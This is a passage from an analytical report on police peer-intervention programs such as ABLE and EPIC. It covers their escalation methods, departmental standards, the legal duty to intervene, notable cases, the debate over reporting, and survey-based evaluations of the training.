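ABLE has four levels of direct response, known as PACT: Probe, Alert, Challenge and Take Action. Georgetown adapted them from a method that Besco, the retired airline pilot, devised for junior crew. Georgetown Law's *Deep Dive* (2025), the refresher that Baltimore is teaching in 2026, gives examples from police work.

An officer probes when there is time for a quick exchange. He might ask, "Hey, is that in policy?" or suggest a different approach and ask whether it sounds good. If the answer is unhelpful, or the situation is more serious, he alerts his colleague by naming the problem, for example, "This approach is escalating the situation when we really don't need to." He challenges his colleague by explaining what will happen if the behavior continues and giving him a chance to stop. One example ends, "Change your position before he gets hurt; don't make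 me move you." Taking action means stepping in physically, removing the colleague from the scene, correcting a dangerous mistake or warning others about it.

With each grade, the colleague has less control over what happens next. A probe is a question, so it leaves the decision with him. An alert is a statement, which he can ignore but can't answer with a no. A challenge commits the intervener to doing something if nothing changes, and taking action removes the colleague's choice. Thomas Lane's question about rolling George Floyd onto his side was a probe. When Chauvin refused, Lane lacked the kind of next step that the later grades provide.

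Georgetown tells officers that PACT "is not a step-by-step process," though it looks like one. They should choose a response according to how urgent and severe the situation is. For example, an officer whose colleague is choking a handcuffed man should not start with a question about policy. Lundy makes a similar distinction. New Orleans officers learn to take their time with a personal problem or a minor discourtesy, and perhaps speak in private. When a colleague uses excessive force, they "cannot be subtle" and must restrain the colleague.

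An officer who starts too gently may waste time while someone is being hurt, but starting too forcefully can be dangerous if the officer has misread the scene. In one of the refresher's discussion scenarios, two officers are calmly interviewing a witness to a carjacking when one of them draws his Taser and shouts at the witness to back off. He may have lost his temper or seen a weapon. Instructors ask the class how to keep everyone safe with so little time and information, and the slides include no model answer.

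### Words agreed in advance

Each ABLE department can choose a reminder word that all its officers understand. Georgetown's examples use the program's name, as in "Hey partner, ABLE." In a training video from Washington State's police academy, an officer who sees her partner getting agitated says "recover," and the two swap roles. Sergeant Ernest Luster told Kaste that New Orleans officers "yell out EPIC" when a colleague seems about to overstep, and that they use the name as a verb.

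New Orleans also teaches an older radio signal, 10-12. Officially it means "be discreet," but officers came to use it with each other to mean anything from "calm down" to "stop right now," depending on tone. Lundy argues that a code gets through to an officer under extreme stress better than ordinary speech. He offers no test of this, and Baltimore's clip suggests that touch may work even better.

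A phrase can also work by giving the officer an excuse to leave. The title of Pelfrey's *Sergeant Coffee Needs You* (2024), an evaluation of a bystander training program, would do this well. An officer who hears that a sergeant needs him can walk away without admitting that he was losing control, even if the sergeant doesn't exist. The 2024 facilitator guide suggests a similar distraction, telling a colleague that "sarge" needs him.

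Agreeing on a phrase beforehand helps an officer speak up. He does not have to think of a tactful sentence while frightened. His colleague knows the phrase comes from training they both had, so it sounds less like a personal accusation or insubordination. The suspect and any onlookers may not realize that one officer has corrected another, which makes it easier for the colleague to back down. Other officers who hear the phrase learn that someone thinks there is a problem, which weakens the pluralistic ignorance that keeps a group silent.

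But a code word only works on people who know it. The New Orleans Police Department describes an incident in which Sergeant Terrence Wilson was present when a deputy from another agency kicked a man in the head as he lay face-down during handcuffing. Wilson told the deputy, "Stop and back away. We don't do that here!" The deputy might not have understood "EPIC," and there was no reason to be discreet after such a kick. Discretion also keeps the public from seeing officers correct one another.

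### Learning to accept correction

Georgetown's list of inhibitors includes the fear that the other officer will reject an intervention. Training officers to accept intervention therefore also helps the intervener, who is more likely to speak up if he expects his colleague to listen. Officers are probably easier to persuade when they are calm in a classroom than during a fight, so the programs ask for their agreement in advance.

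The EPIC pin makes that agreement visible to recruits. Paul Noel, then third in command of the New Orleans police, said in The Philadelphia Citizen's *Ethical Policing* that his pin "gives permission to a brand new recruit in advance" to call him out. When he was a 20-year-old rookie serving with Vietnam veterans, older officers told him to look the other way. A recruit who corrects Noel still takes a risk, but no longer has to guess whether Noel thinks recruits should correct him.

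The pin is voluntary, and most officers wore it, according to the Citizen. But those most likely to resent correction have the least reason to put it on, and others may wear it because their commanders do. Officers can believe the permission to intervene only when somebody uses it and nothing bad happens to him. Georgetown's facilitator guide similarly advises supervisors to tell their officers explicitly to intervene with them, and warns that this works only if the supervisors then accept interventions and support the officers who make them.

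Luster told Kaste about an arrest in which a handcuffed suspect tried to kick him. Luster, a 22-year veteran, was ready to fight, but an officer with two years on the job said "Sarge" and put his hands on Luster's chest. Luster thought of EPIC and walked away. He believes the younger man may have saved his career. Luster's training was as important as what the officer did, since another sergeant might have taken the hands on his chest as an assault.

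Both programs teach officers to accept correction. Lundy says New Orleans requires officers to accept an *appropriate* intervention. Under Baltimore's lesson plan, officers should accept even a misguided one in the spirit of peer support, provided the colleague acted in good faith. That makes sense when a colleague suggests stepping away from an argument, but less sense when a colleague tries to pull an officer off a suspect who is reaching for a gun, since that officer may be the only one who can see the gun.

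ABLE also teaches officers what to do after an intervention. The recipient should consider thanking the intervener, though not necessarily in public, and think about what led to the incident and whether he needs more support. Lundy tells officers that a colleague who rejects their advice may still think about it at home, and that they should follow up or raise the matter with someone of higher rank.

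### A recruit and his training officer

The 2024 refresher includes a role play between a rookie and a field training officer with ten years on the job. The class learns that the training officer has a temper, is sick of people talking back and does not want to be embarrassed in front of a driver. The rookie wants to get him away from the driver without embarrassing or angering him. The guide warns instructors that some officers will find it hard to imagine a trainee doing this, and tells them to explain that the practice is meant to make trainees more likely to do it.

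Suppose the man is out of his car, sitting handcuffed on the curb. He has insulted the training officer, who is bending over him and shouting, a finger close to his face. The recruit takes a breath and moves into the training officer's view. The recruit could then combine ABLE's tactics as follows.

| Response | The recruit's words or action | Sign that it has failed | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
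| Distract | "I'll walk him to the car. Could you call Sarge for us?" | The training officer keeps shouting and does not look up | Use the department's code word |
| Reminder word | "Hey partner, ABLE." | "Not now." | Suggest a way out of the confrontation |
| Probe | "He's cuffed. I think we should put him in the car. Okay?" | "When I'm done with him." | Stop asking and name the problem |
| Alert | "You're angry, and he can't defend himself. Somebody's going to get hurt." | He grabs the man by the collar | Give an instruction and a warning from within arm's reach |
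| Challenge | "Let go of him. Step back, or I'll move you." | He tightens his grip or raises his free hand | Move him at once |
| Take Action | Steps between them, pushes him back and says, "I've got him." | He tries to get past | Stay between them, restrain him if necessary and call other officers and a supervisor |

The first three responses let the training officer leave with his dignity intact. After that, the recruit stops giving him the choice because he has already chosen badly. The exchange might take half a minute. If the training officer had raised his fist at the start, the recruit should have gone straight to the last row. If another officer is present, the recruit can ask him to take charge of the handcuffed man or help move the training officer, without first trying everything else.

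Afterwards, somebody should check the man for injuries, a step missing from ABLE's after-the-event slides, which cover thanking a colleague, offering him support and considering whether to report. Baltimore's lesson plan includes two examples about reporting. If an officer hits a handcuffed person and a colleague stops him before he kicks, the colleague must report it because misconduct has already occurred. If the colleague takes over before the officer loses his temper, there is nothing to report. The grabbed collar falls between these two examples, and under the plan, officers who are unsure should ask a supervisor.

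The hardest moment for the recruit may come when the training officer answers, "When I'm done with him." The recruit has tried to intervene tactfully and has been refused by someone who will grade his work. A role play can teach him what to say next, but it doesn't recreate the risk of saying it, because the classmate playing the training officer can't fail him.

### Saving a career or protecting the public

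The first of EPIC's five goals, as listed by Police1, is to help officers understand that intervention can save careers. Baltimore's lesson plan describes its program as fundamentally about officer wellness and safety. Programs have a practical reason to stress the benefit to officers. Sergeant Veal, a Philadelphia instructor, says in the COPS Office's *ABLE Voices* that officers are suspicious of anything new but become enthusiastic when they see that the training is for their benefit. That emphasis also gives an officer who dislikes the person under arrest a reason to protect that person.

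The career argument is weaker when an officer thinks that nobody is filming or that the department will back him, because he then has little reason to worry about his job. A more serious weakness is that concern for a colleague's career is also a reason to lie for him once the harm is done. Moore could have saved Williams's career by stopping him from beating Raymond Robair. After the beating, a cover-up may have looked like the best way to save his career, whereas an officer whose main concern was Robair would have told the doctors.

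In one of ABLE's sample challenges, an officer tells a colleague to change his hold before the suspect gets hurt. In another, the officer offers to take over before the suspect "pushes you to do something he can make a case about." The second may be easier for an angry colleague to hear because the officer takes his side. But it also blames the suspect and treats a complaint, rather than an injury, as the harm to avoid.

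Instructors could use the career argument to win over a suspicious class and still make injury to another person the reason for acting. Georgetown's slides are compatible with this approach, since they list harm to officers and harm to the community together and put empathy and a duty to protect others first among the motives for intervening. Veal's observation supports the career argument only as a way of getting officers to listen. A department could teach the two versions to different classes to test whether the argument also makes officers more willing to protect a stranger.

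### Mistakes, misconduct and health together

ABLE's three pillars are preventing misconduct, reducing mistakes and promoting health and wellness. The refreshers mix all three, with officers discussing how to stop a drunk colleague from driving home from a bar, what to do when men in a group text disparage women officers, and whom to approach about a colleague who was visibly upset at a child-abuse call.

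One argument for combining them is that trouble often begins with exhaustion or stress, when a private conversation may be enough. Another is that officers who get used to mentioning small problems will find a serious intervention less strange. An officer may go years without seeing a colleague beat someone, but he will often see a careless search or a partner who hasn't slept. Officers' health also matters for its own sake. According to the New Orleans Police Department's slides, *Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC) Peer Intervention Program* (2016), officers are on average more likely to die by suicide than to be shot by an armed attacker.

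Still, a department could count many supportive conversations about sleep and drinking as interventions even if no officer ever stopped a colleague from assaulting someone. The two kinds of intervention also require different skills. ABLE tells officers approaching a stressed colleague that their job is to listen, not to fix the problem, but an officer who sees a colleague kneeling on someone's neck should stop him.

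Some misconduct also has little to do with stress. Baltimore's lesson plan cites the city's Gun Trace Task Force, whose officers robbed people and planned some of the robberies. Asking those officers how they were coping would not have addressed the cause. The lesson plan uses the case to argue that large abuses start small. That may be true, but once officers are stealing together, they share an interest in silence. The combined approach seems best suited to the officers whom the New Orleans slides call "neither saints nor villains."

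### Whether one day is enough

New Orleans advertised EPIC as "Only Eight Hours of Training," which would appeal to a busy department. Noel later told WGNO, a local television station, that officers should train as much for peer intervention as they do with firearms, which most will never have to use. ABLE requires far less training than that. Officers take an eight-hour course and a two-hour refresher in each later year, for a total of 26 hours in their first ten years, and they spend much of that time in discussion.

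Some departments provide less extensive training. The New Mexico Law Enforcement Academy's *Peer to Peer Intervention* (2026) is a one-hour online lesson with videos and a final test. It covers much of the same material, including ways to approach a superior, such as offering a solution instead of a problem. According to its text, training should also include role plays, but an officer alone at a computer cannot do them, so he can learn that he should challenge a sergeant without practicing how to do it aloud.

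The Citizen describes the experience of New Orleans detective Jeraire Bridges, whose EPIC class rehearsed what to do if a suspect spat at them. The next day, a man he was restraining spat in his face. Bridges turned the man's head away, as he had in the role play, and took him to the station without further trouble. Trainers hope for this kind of result, but Bridges had practiced the exact situation a day earlier, and he had to control himself rather than a colleague.

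The 2024 refresher describes a less reassuring study by Daniel Simons and Michael Schlosser. The researchers put a gun in plain view on a car's dashboard and had 100 police trainees and 75 experienced officers make what the participants believed was a routine training stop. The experienced officers, who averaged more than 12 years on the job, missed the gun a third of the time, and trainees missed it more often. Experience did not make officers reliable at noticing a danger to themselves, and they may be worse at noticing a danger to someone else while they are busy with a suspect.

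One day of training is probably enough to teach officers a shared word, let commanders give them permission to intervene in front of their colleagues, and introduce the idea of escalating after a refusal. Baltimore's lesson plan is also meant to build "muscle memory" for intervening, which is a lot to expect from a few classroom role plays. ABLE's rules partly address this by requiring departments to include active bystandership in courses on subjects such as the use of force, traffic stops and vehicle pursuits, mainly through practical scenarios.

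Those scenarios could be a harder test if instructors did not announce them. The officers in Simons and Schlosser's study did not know that anyone was studying them. A department could run an ordinary arrest exercise in which the instructor playing the senior officer loses his temper, and see whether the trainee steps in, how long he takes, and what he does when the instructor tells him to mind his own business.

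## Rules and protections that training depends on

Classes alone cannot protect a recruit from a training officer he has corrected, so ABLE also sets requirements for the department. Georgetown Law trains only departments that commit to its program standards, which cover who vouches for the program, who keeps it going, and how the department treats officers who intervene and those who do not.

### What departments promise

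The table lists the main standards, which Georgetown last revised in August 2022. In the last two columns, the entries on the letters draw on Georgetown's stated reasons for requiring them. The other entries are inferences from what each rule requires.

| What the department must do | Failure it guards against | How it may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Submit letters from its chief, the leader of its city or county, and two independent community groups | A chief adopts the program quietly and later drops it quietly | The department chooses which groups to ask |
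| Train every officer and recruit, using certified instructors | An officer intervenes with a colleague who has never heard of the program | Attendance records do not show a shortened course |
| Appoint a program coordinator | Interest fades once the classes are over | The coordinator may have no power over commanders |
| Ban retaliation and investigate it | Officers keep quiet because they fear reprisal | Ostracism leaves little evidence |
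| Investigate apparent failures to intervene | Officers treat the duty as optional | Witnesses deny having seen anything |
| Recognize a successful intervention as a possible mitigating factor in discipline | An officer who has already crossed a line sees no reason to stop | The benefit is only possible, so nobody can count on it |
| Offer free or cheap mental-health care to all staff | An officer persuades a colleague to get help and there is none | Officers may doubt that the care is confidential |
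| Survey staff before and after training | Nobody learns whether the class changed anything | Georgetown normally publishes only pooled results, so residents cannot see their own department's |

Georgetown hopes that a department will find it harder to backslide after announcing its intentions, and that the groups that vouched for it will complain if it does. The department has to update each letter-writer every year, and a new chief has to send a new letter, which makes the program less dependent on the person who introduced it. Sponsors have included local chapters of the NAACP, universities, churches and museums. Some of these groups know a lot about local policing, but a museum is unlikely to hear about it if an officer is given bad shifts for correcting a sergeant.

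The ban on retaliation rightly covers ostracism as well as punishment, since many officers expect to be ostracized. It will probably work better against formal reprisals, because a department can reverse a transfer or a poor evaluation but cannot order officers to socialize with a colleague. The most frightening reprisal, responding slowly when a colleague needs backup, is also hard to prove because officers can arrive late for innocent reasons.

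The rule on failures to intervene may discourage officers from reporting misconduct they did not stop. Suppose an officer freezes while a colleague hits a handcuffed man, and an hour later regrets it and wants to tell a supervisor. Georgetown Law's standards require the department to investigate any apparent failure to intervene, so by reporting the assault he also reports himself. This gives him another reason to claim he didn't see it. The standards offer possible leniency for a successful intervention but do not mention leniency for a witness who comes forward late. Departments could reduce this problem by also treating a prompt and truthful report as mitigation.

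To follow up on these promises, Georgetown says in its answers to departments' questions that it keeps in regular contact with each agency and that its staff may ask for policies and internal messages or interview officers. Under its standards, however, each department must certify its own compliance, and Georgetown does not audit it. If a department withdraws or stops complying, Georgetown removes the department's name from the website, takes back the training materials and tells the community groups. This penalty is mild, and Georgetown can impose it only if it finds out. An officer punished for intervening would have to rely on the department's own investigators, a court or the press.

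### The duty to intervene in law

Long before ABLE, American courts held that officers had to stop colleagues from violating people's rights. People enforce this duty mainly through a federal civil-rights law of 1871 that lets them sue state and local officials personally. In *Byrd v. Brishke* (1972), a man said Chicago officers had beaten him in a tavern, but he could not identify the ones who hit him. The federal appeals court in Chicago let him pursue claims against the officers who had been there. It held that an officer may not ignore colleagues who unlawfully punish someone in his presence, whether or not he supervises them.

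Holding bystanders liable made the code of silence less useful in court. Everyone escapes liability when only the attackers are liable and nobody will name them, but making bystanders liable too gives an officer who did nothing a reason to say who did what.

The same court gave the usual modern test in *Yang v. Hardin* (1994). A Chicago shopkeeper accused an officer of stealing a pair of shorts during a burglary call. The officer drove off with the shopkeeper clinging to the car and tried to throw him off, while his partner, Hardin, did nothing. The court held that an officer who is present is liable if two conditions are met:

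- He had reason to know that a colleague was using excessive force, making an unjustified arrest or violating the Constitution in some other way.
- He had a realistic opportunity to prevent the harm.

The court thought Hardin could at least have called for help or cautioned his partner to stop. A spoken warning may therefore be the minimum the law requires, and ABLE spends much of its training day teaching officers to give one.

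Whether an officer had a realistic opportunity to intervene depends on time, distance and what the officer could see. In *O'Neill v. Krzeminski* (1988), a federal appeals court in New York held that an officer had no realistic chance to prevent three blows a colleague struck in quick succession. The officers around George Floyd had more than nine minutes to intervene. Most cases fall between these two, and courts often leave the question to a jury.

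In *Policing Requires an 'EPIC' Shift*, a 2019 paper for the think tank R Street Institute, Felton names three rulings that EPIC's instructors use to show officers their own legal risk. In one, *Putman v. Gerloff* (1981), a deputy had failed to stop his superior, so the ruling counters the objection that a subordinate has no business interfering. Felton regards the threat of liability as a tangible reason to intervene, but the threat is weaker than it looks because cities nearly always pay. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that officers in 44 large jurisdictions had personally paid 0.02 percent of the money awarded in civil-rights cases.

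Criminal cases are rarer but frighten officers more. *Growing Movement Teaches Cops To Confront Misconduct* (Knezevich, 2023) reports that a federal jury found all three officers with Derek Chauvin had been deliberately indifferent to Floyd's medical needs, and that two of them, Tou Thao and J. Alexander Kueng, had also failed to stop Chauvin's use of force. Prosecutors did not charge the third, Thomas Lane, with failing to intervene. Lane had asked about rolling Floyd over, but he still went to prison because he was also responsible for Floyd, whose legs he was holding.

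Under these rulings, an officer may be sued if he does nothing, but none of them protects him if he intervenes and his sergeant retaliates. Several states have tried to deal with both problems since 2020. Colorado's law, passed within weeks of Floyd's death, requires officers to stop unlawful force regardless of the chain of command, makes failure to do so a misdemeanor, and forbids retaliation. Massachusetts followed in December 2020, with an exception for when intervening would put the officer or someone else in imminent danger. A 2021 California law allows departments to discipline an officer who stood by as severely as the one who used excessive force. More than a dozen states now have some version of the duty.

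Most of these laws deal with force, so they leave out much of what ABLE covers, such as a false report, an illegal search or a colleague who is drunk. They also define when an officer must act, but not how to do it. In its answers to departments, Georgetown Law says that older courses, unlike ABLE, often stress the legal duty to intervene but not the skill.

### What intervening can cost

In November 2006, Officer Cariol Horne answered a call in Buffalo, New York, where a colleague, Gregory Kwiatkowski, was arresting Neal Mack. Horne said that Kwiatkowski was choking Mack, who was in handcuffs, and that when she pulled his arm away he punched her in the face. Kwiatkowski denied the choking. The department decided that Horne had endangered her colleagues, and in 2008 it fired her after 19 years, a year short of the 20 she needed for her pension. Kwiatkowski also won a defamation suit against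 her.

Kwiatkowski pleaded guilty in 2018 to using unlawful force on four handcuffed teenagers in 2009, the year after Horne lost her job. In 2020, Buffalo passed a law named after Horne that requires officers to intervene and protects those who do. In April 2021, 13 years after her dismissal, a state judge overturned it and awarded her back pay and a pension.

A better-written policy might not have protected Horne, because the dispute was largely about what had happened. Her department thought it was punishing her for attacking a colleague during an arrest, not for stopping a chokehold. Under any ban on retaliation, someone has to decide which of these took place, and ABLE's standards leave that decision to the department. An outside investigator would give officers who intervene stronger protection, especially when the colleague they stopped is more popular than they are.

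Video settled that question in Sunrise, Florida. In November 2021, Sergeant Christopher Pullease leaned into a patrol car and pointed pepper spray at a handcuffed man. A much younger officer ran up and pulled him back by his belt. Pullease then seized her by the throat and pushed her against another car. The police chief took him off duty and publicly praised the officer. In July 2022, prosecutors charged Pullease with battery on a law-enforcement officer and other offenses.

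The officer in Sunrise got what Horne had needed, including a recording of the incident and a chief who backed her. But that support came after she had put her hands on Sergeant Pullease without knowing how he would react, while several other officers stood nearby. If one of them had moved in with her, Pullease might have found it harder to attack her. Training every officer in a department also matters because an intervener may need help from colleagues who understand at once what she is doing.

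Neither kind of support helped Tyre Nichols. On January 7, 2023, Memphis officers stopped the 29-year-old in his car, and after he ran from them, five members of a street-crime unit beat him. He died three days later. The Memphis police had required officers to intervene since 2020, but nobody stopped the beating, and other officers who arrived stood around while Nichols lay injured on the ground. Two of the five men pleaded guilty to federal civil-rights charges. In May 2025, a state jury acquitted the other three of all state charges, including murder.

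The case shows that a written duty can fail. It would count against peer-intervention training only if these officers had taken it, and against ABLE's model only if the department had also supplied the protections that go with it. Memphis does suggest a limit that more training might not overcome. Peer intervention needs at least one officer who has not joined in, and the members of a close unit may all take part before any of them thinks of himself as a witness. Regularly rotating officers through such a unit, or having a supervisor visit unannounced, may prevent more harm than more training.

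### Whether officers should report what they stop

ABLE's most disputed feature is that it adds no duty to report. Georgetown Law says that if an incident is not reportable under a department's existing policy, "it does not become so" when the department joins.

Aronie defended this approach in 2020, when Boston was about to adopt EPIC. In the Boston Institute for Nonprofit Journalism article *Is Peer Intervention for Cops an EPIC Fail in the Making?*, he said that new reporting requirements might discourage officers from stepping in. For example, an officer might hear his partner's voice rising at a traffic stop. If saying "I got this" means he must name his partner in a report by the end of the shift, he will want to be sure that his partner is about to do something wrong, and the best moment to act will pass while he decides. The partner, who knows that a report will follow, also has a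 reason to argue that no intervention was necessary.

A reporting duty could also make colleagues see the intervener as an informer, a suspicion that EPIC's designers had to overcome in New Orleans. Bob Masterson, a California police captain who teaches ABLE, told Knezevich that the program helps officers who fear the stigma of "being the snitch." Felton favors dealing with misconduct directly and discreetly instead of relying on reports and suspensions. He adds that replacing an officer can cost a department $65,000 or more, though a city that keeps a violent officer may pay much more in settlements.

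One argument against letting officers decide whether to report an intervention is that supervisors may not learn that an officer needs stopping repeatedly. Suppose five partners each calm the same officer down in a year. Each thinks the officer was just having a bad day, and no supervisor learns that it has happened five times. The department finds out only when a sixth partner intervenes too late to prevent misconduct. Aronie told BINJ that most departments would take heed of even one intervention, but they can do so only if somebody tells them about it.

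Secrecy also affects people outside the department. A person who was shoved by an officer before a colleague intervened may have grounds for a complaint, but may have no witness if the officers keep quiet. Residents who see complaints falling cannot tell whether officers are behaving better or hiding more. Jamarhl Crawford, a Boston activist, raised the general problem when he asked who would be "the watchdog" if the program went wrong.

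Matthew Nesvet, an anthropologist, audited the New Orleans police under the consent decree but did not study EPIC at the time. He told BINJ that the constant assurances that such programs are not about accountability or punishment show that police want to avoid both. He also pointed out that a lone officer cannot end a department's policy of stopping and frisking young people in a poor neighborhood. The second criticism is correct, though it applies to most training. Peer intervention can stop an officer from breaking the rules, but it does little when the rules themselves cause the harm.

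The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because ABLE leaves existing duties in place, and those duties have grown. Colorado requires an officer who stops a colleague's excessive force to report it in writing within ten days. Massachusetts requires officers who witness excessive force to report it by the end of their shift. *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey* (Isaza, McManus and Marston, 2025) describes a statewide policy that requires officers of every rank to intervene against improper force and report it to a supervisor immediately. Denver, Boston and New Jersey all use ABLE, so officers there are still legally required to report excessive force when a colleague has stopped it.

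Intervention sometimes produces a report that would not otherwise exist. Knezevich describes a training problem in which an officer has left his use of force out of an arrest report to avoid extra paperwork. If a colleague persuades him to include it, the public learns more than it would have without the program.

The remaining case is the near miss, where an officer stopped a colleague before any violation. The defenders have the better argument about a single near miss, since there is little to report except what somebody seemed likely to do, but the critics have the better argument about repeated ones. A department could give some weight to both by letting officers tell the program coordinator about near misses in confidence, and having the coordinator act only when several colleagues name the same person. Officers would have to trust the coordinator, which might take time.

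Researchers could test Aronie's claim that reporting rules deter intervention by comparing how often officers say they intervene before and after a state introduces a reporting duty, using a state without one as a control. If interventions do not fall, the main argument for keeping them off the record becomes much weaker.

### New Jersey's rollout

New Jersey shows how much of a program remains when a state requires every officer to take it. In December 2020, Attorney General Gurbir Grewal announced new rules on the use of force, a statewide system for reporting it, and two compulsory courses for all officers, including those in prisons and jails. The courses were ABLE and the Police Executive Research Forum's ICAT, which teaches officers to calm dangerous encounters and takes 12 hours. The order covered more than 500 departments and about 31,000 officers.

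By April 2023, 29,474 officers had completed ABLE, or 94.6 percent of the state's officers. That is a high rate for a state with so many small departments, though the training took longer than planned. Grewal's office first set a deadline of December 31, 2021, then moved it to April 2022 and again to September 2022, partly because of the pandemic. Two counties were still training in 2023.

Isaza and colleagues at the National Policing Institute, a research organization, interviewed all 24 coordinators responsible for the training, one for each of the 21 counties and three statewide agencies. Every coordinator kept average class sizes to 30 or fewer and used at least two instructors, as Georgetown requires, but many departed from the design in other ways.

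| What the ABLE course requires | What the 24 coordinators reported |
|---|---|
| Eight hours | 11 held to eight hours; 12 ran shorter courses, down to five and a half hours; one took ten |
| Small-group role plays in which every officer practices | 3 used small groups; 21 had a handful of people perform while the others watched |
| No changes to the materials | 21 said they had made none |

The role plays are the most serious loss. Three of the four were designed for small groups so that each officer would have a turn, but most of New Jersey's officers probably watched somebody else intervene instead of practicing it themselves. One coordinator dropped the role plays because officers would not take part. The counties differ in size, so these answers do not give an exact share of officers. The 94.6 percent includes any officer who sat through the five and a half hours, even one who never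 spoke.

The coordinators' last answer is hard to reconcile with the other two. Most believed they had left the course unchanged, probably because they were thinking of the slides. A department certifying itself could make the same mistake, which is a reason to have an outsider sit in on a few classes.

Some of the trouble came from a lack of instructors. Nine coordinators struggled to keep them over the 13 months of training. A few instructors never taught a class or showed up only occasionally, and others left because their own departments wanted them back or they lost interest. Several coordinators described burnout among the reliable ones. It is cheap for ABLE to rely on local instructors, but this works only if police chiefs are willing to lend good officers for months.

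Eleven coordinators also complained that the role plays were unrealistic, and 11 said the day was too long or repetitive. Six said a staged intervention in a video from Washington State was unbelievable. Shortening the day and having most officers watch the role plays may therefore have been partly a response to bored classes. If so, Georgetown might give officers more practice in the same day by writing better scenes and cutting some of the lecture.

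Compliance was better for the written rules than for the classes. Isaza and colleagues asked departments for their policies on force in 2022, and 168 sent one. Eleven of these lacked the state's core principles, which include the duties to intervene and report. The researchers set nine of the 11 aside as outdated and reported nearly complete compliance, with only two policies falling short. But they also assumed that the nine were in use at the time. On that assumption, about one in 15 of the departments that sent a policy had not written the new duty into its rules. Two-thirds of departments sent no policy, and they may well have been the less diligent ones.

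Many departments went further than the state required. Some told supervisors to issue a direct order when they see an officer using improper force. Others extended the ban on retaliation to protect officers who cooperate with an investigation, which helps witnesses who neither intervened nor made the first report.

Isaza and colleagues also surveyed the state's police chiefs and other executives in late 2023 and early 2024, and 139 of 524 replied. Just over half had found it difficult to spare officers for the training. About 35 percent agreed that the state had considered officers' views when designing the reforms, and the same share disagreed. Some of this resentment was predictable, because ABLE's standards were written for chiefs who had asked to join and signed a letter, while New Jersey's attorney general had made the decision for them.

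Still, 67 percent of the chiefs agreed that ABLE had benefited their agency, and about half said the reforms had made officers more comfortable intervening. Only 14 percent thought misconduct had fallen. These are the chiefs' impressions, and the same research team studied officers' attitudes and the use of force separately.

Twelve executives gave longer interviews in 2025. Seven called the reforms "too cookie-cutter," and three complained that the attorney general's office had not monitored or enforced them. Some also mentioned that small departments often have only one officer to send to a call. Even if that officer is well trained and fully protected from retaliation, no colleague is there to stop him, and no ABLE standard addresses this problem.

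The largest gap was in follow-up training after the first round of classes. New Jersey's order left out ABLE's yearly refresher. When Isaza and colleagues asked chiefs about refreshers, 20 said they had held one, 39 said they planned to, and 71 had done neither. Two of the executives they interviewed wanted the attorney general to require refreshers.

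## How training changes what officers say

New Jersey's chiefs see few interventions themselves, so they could give only their impressions of whether officers had become more comfortable intervening. Researchers have also questioned officers in New Jersey, Baltimore, North Carolina and a mid-Atlantic city, and the answers favored the training in all four places. The strength of this evidence depends on what the researchers compared the answers with, and on how well officers' answers predict what they do when a colleague loses his temper.

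### Baltimore officers at the end of the class

Baltimore's evaluators surveyed officers as soon as they had finished the city's EPIC course. *The Impact of Active Bystander Training on Officer Confidence* (Taniguchi, Vovak and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 1,753 usable questionnaires. The Police Foundation's *Do something. Do the right thing* reports that 2,029 people completed the course, so 86 percent of them gave usable answers. That is a very good rate for a survey of police, and a large group of dissenters is unlikely to be missing from the results.

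After the class, 82 percent of officers said they were more likely to intervene. Eighty-six percent were confident that they could intervene with a peer, and 79 percent with a supervisor. Nobody had asked them these questions before the class, so the figures do not show how much the class changed their answers. Some of the confident officers may have been confident already, and those who said they were more likely to intervene were judging their own change at the end of a day spent hearing why they should.

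Comparing the answers to different questions is safer, because the same people answered them on the same day. Officers' answers consistently differed with the rank of the colleague involved. Seventy-six percent expected fellow officers to support them if they intervened, and 70 percent expected a supervising officer to. Taniguchi and colleagues report that officers described intervening with supervisors as the biggest challenge in their written comments. The Police Foundation found that 86 percent felt confident about responding to a coworker's excessive force, while 67 percent felt confident about responding to a supervisor who comes to work hung over. Rank may not explain all of that difference, since excessive force is more urgent than a hangover and the duty to stop it is clearer.

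Officers were also less likely to claim moral courage when the question described more serious consequences. Seventy percent said they would take on an ethical challenge even if it might have negative consequences for them, but only 42 percent said they would raise a moral issue if doing so put themselves or others in jeopardy. Some of the rest may have hesitated because of the danger to others, which is a respectable reason.

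Many respondents wrote that they wanted more training in active bystandership, and more practice with scenarios in particular.

### A change over a year and a comparison of classes

Pelfrey surveyed officers when their department's program was very new and again about a year later, and also held focus groups with officers and supervisors. At first, officers strongly resisted the program. In the second survey, they endorsed intervention significantly more and said they intervened with colleagues more often.

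The early resistance makes this study more convincing than Baltimore's in one respect. Officers had been willing to tell a researcher that they disliked the program, so their later approval is less likely to be politeness alone. But over the year, opponents may have left, policies may have changed, and officers may have learned which answers their commanders wanted to hear. Without a similar department that had no training, Pelfrey could not separate these influences from the effect of the program.

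In a review of earlier research, Isaza and colleagues cite another of Pelfrey's results, that 85 percent of officers in the second survey said the colleague they had intervened with cooperated. Pelfrey had not asked this in the first survey, so nobody knows whether cooperation had improved. The figure may reassure officers who expect a colleague to reject them. However, officers choose when to intervene, and probably choose colleagues who seem likely to listen. A recruit who confronts an angry training officer may be much less likely to get cooperation.

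Raines and Merenda (2023), in *Evaluating implementation of the EPIC peer bystander intervention program*, compared officers who had taken EPIC with officers who had recently taken the ethics class it was replacing in North Carolina's basic police training. They adapted a questionnaire that Carl Klockars and colleagues had developed for the National Institute of Justice. The original describes cases of police misconduct and asks officers how serious each one is and whether they would report it.

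The two groups differed significantly in their answers about reporting and intervening when a colleague uses excessive force, and the EPIC group was more willing to intervene. This is some evidence that EPIC does more than an ordinary ethics class. The evidence would be stronger if officers had been randomly assigned to the courses, because the groups may have differed in their instructors, their backgrounds or what was in the news when they trained. A statistically significant difference may also be small. And officers fresh from basic training have had little time to learn the consequences of correcting a partner they depend on.

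### New Jersey before and after the class

New Jersey's rollout allowed Isaza and colleagues to question far more officers. They collected 15,142 questionnaires just before the ABLE class, from 53 percent of the officers trained, and 12,623 just after it, from 44 percent. Most officers scanned a code in the training room and answered online. The researchers added up the answers to related questions to form three scales.

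| Scale and possible range | Average before | Average after | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of misconduct (14 to 70) | 57.45 | 59.34 | 0.26 |
| Attitudes toward intervening (21 to 105) | 82.11 | 84.75 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood that colleagues would intervene (7 to 35) | 27.80 | 28.62 | 0.16 |

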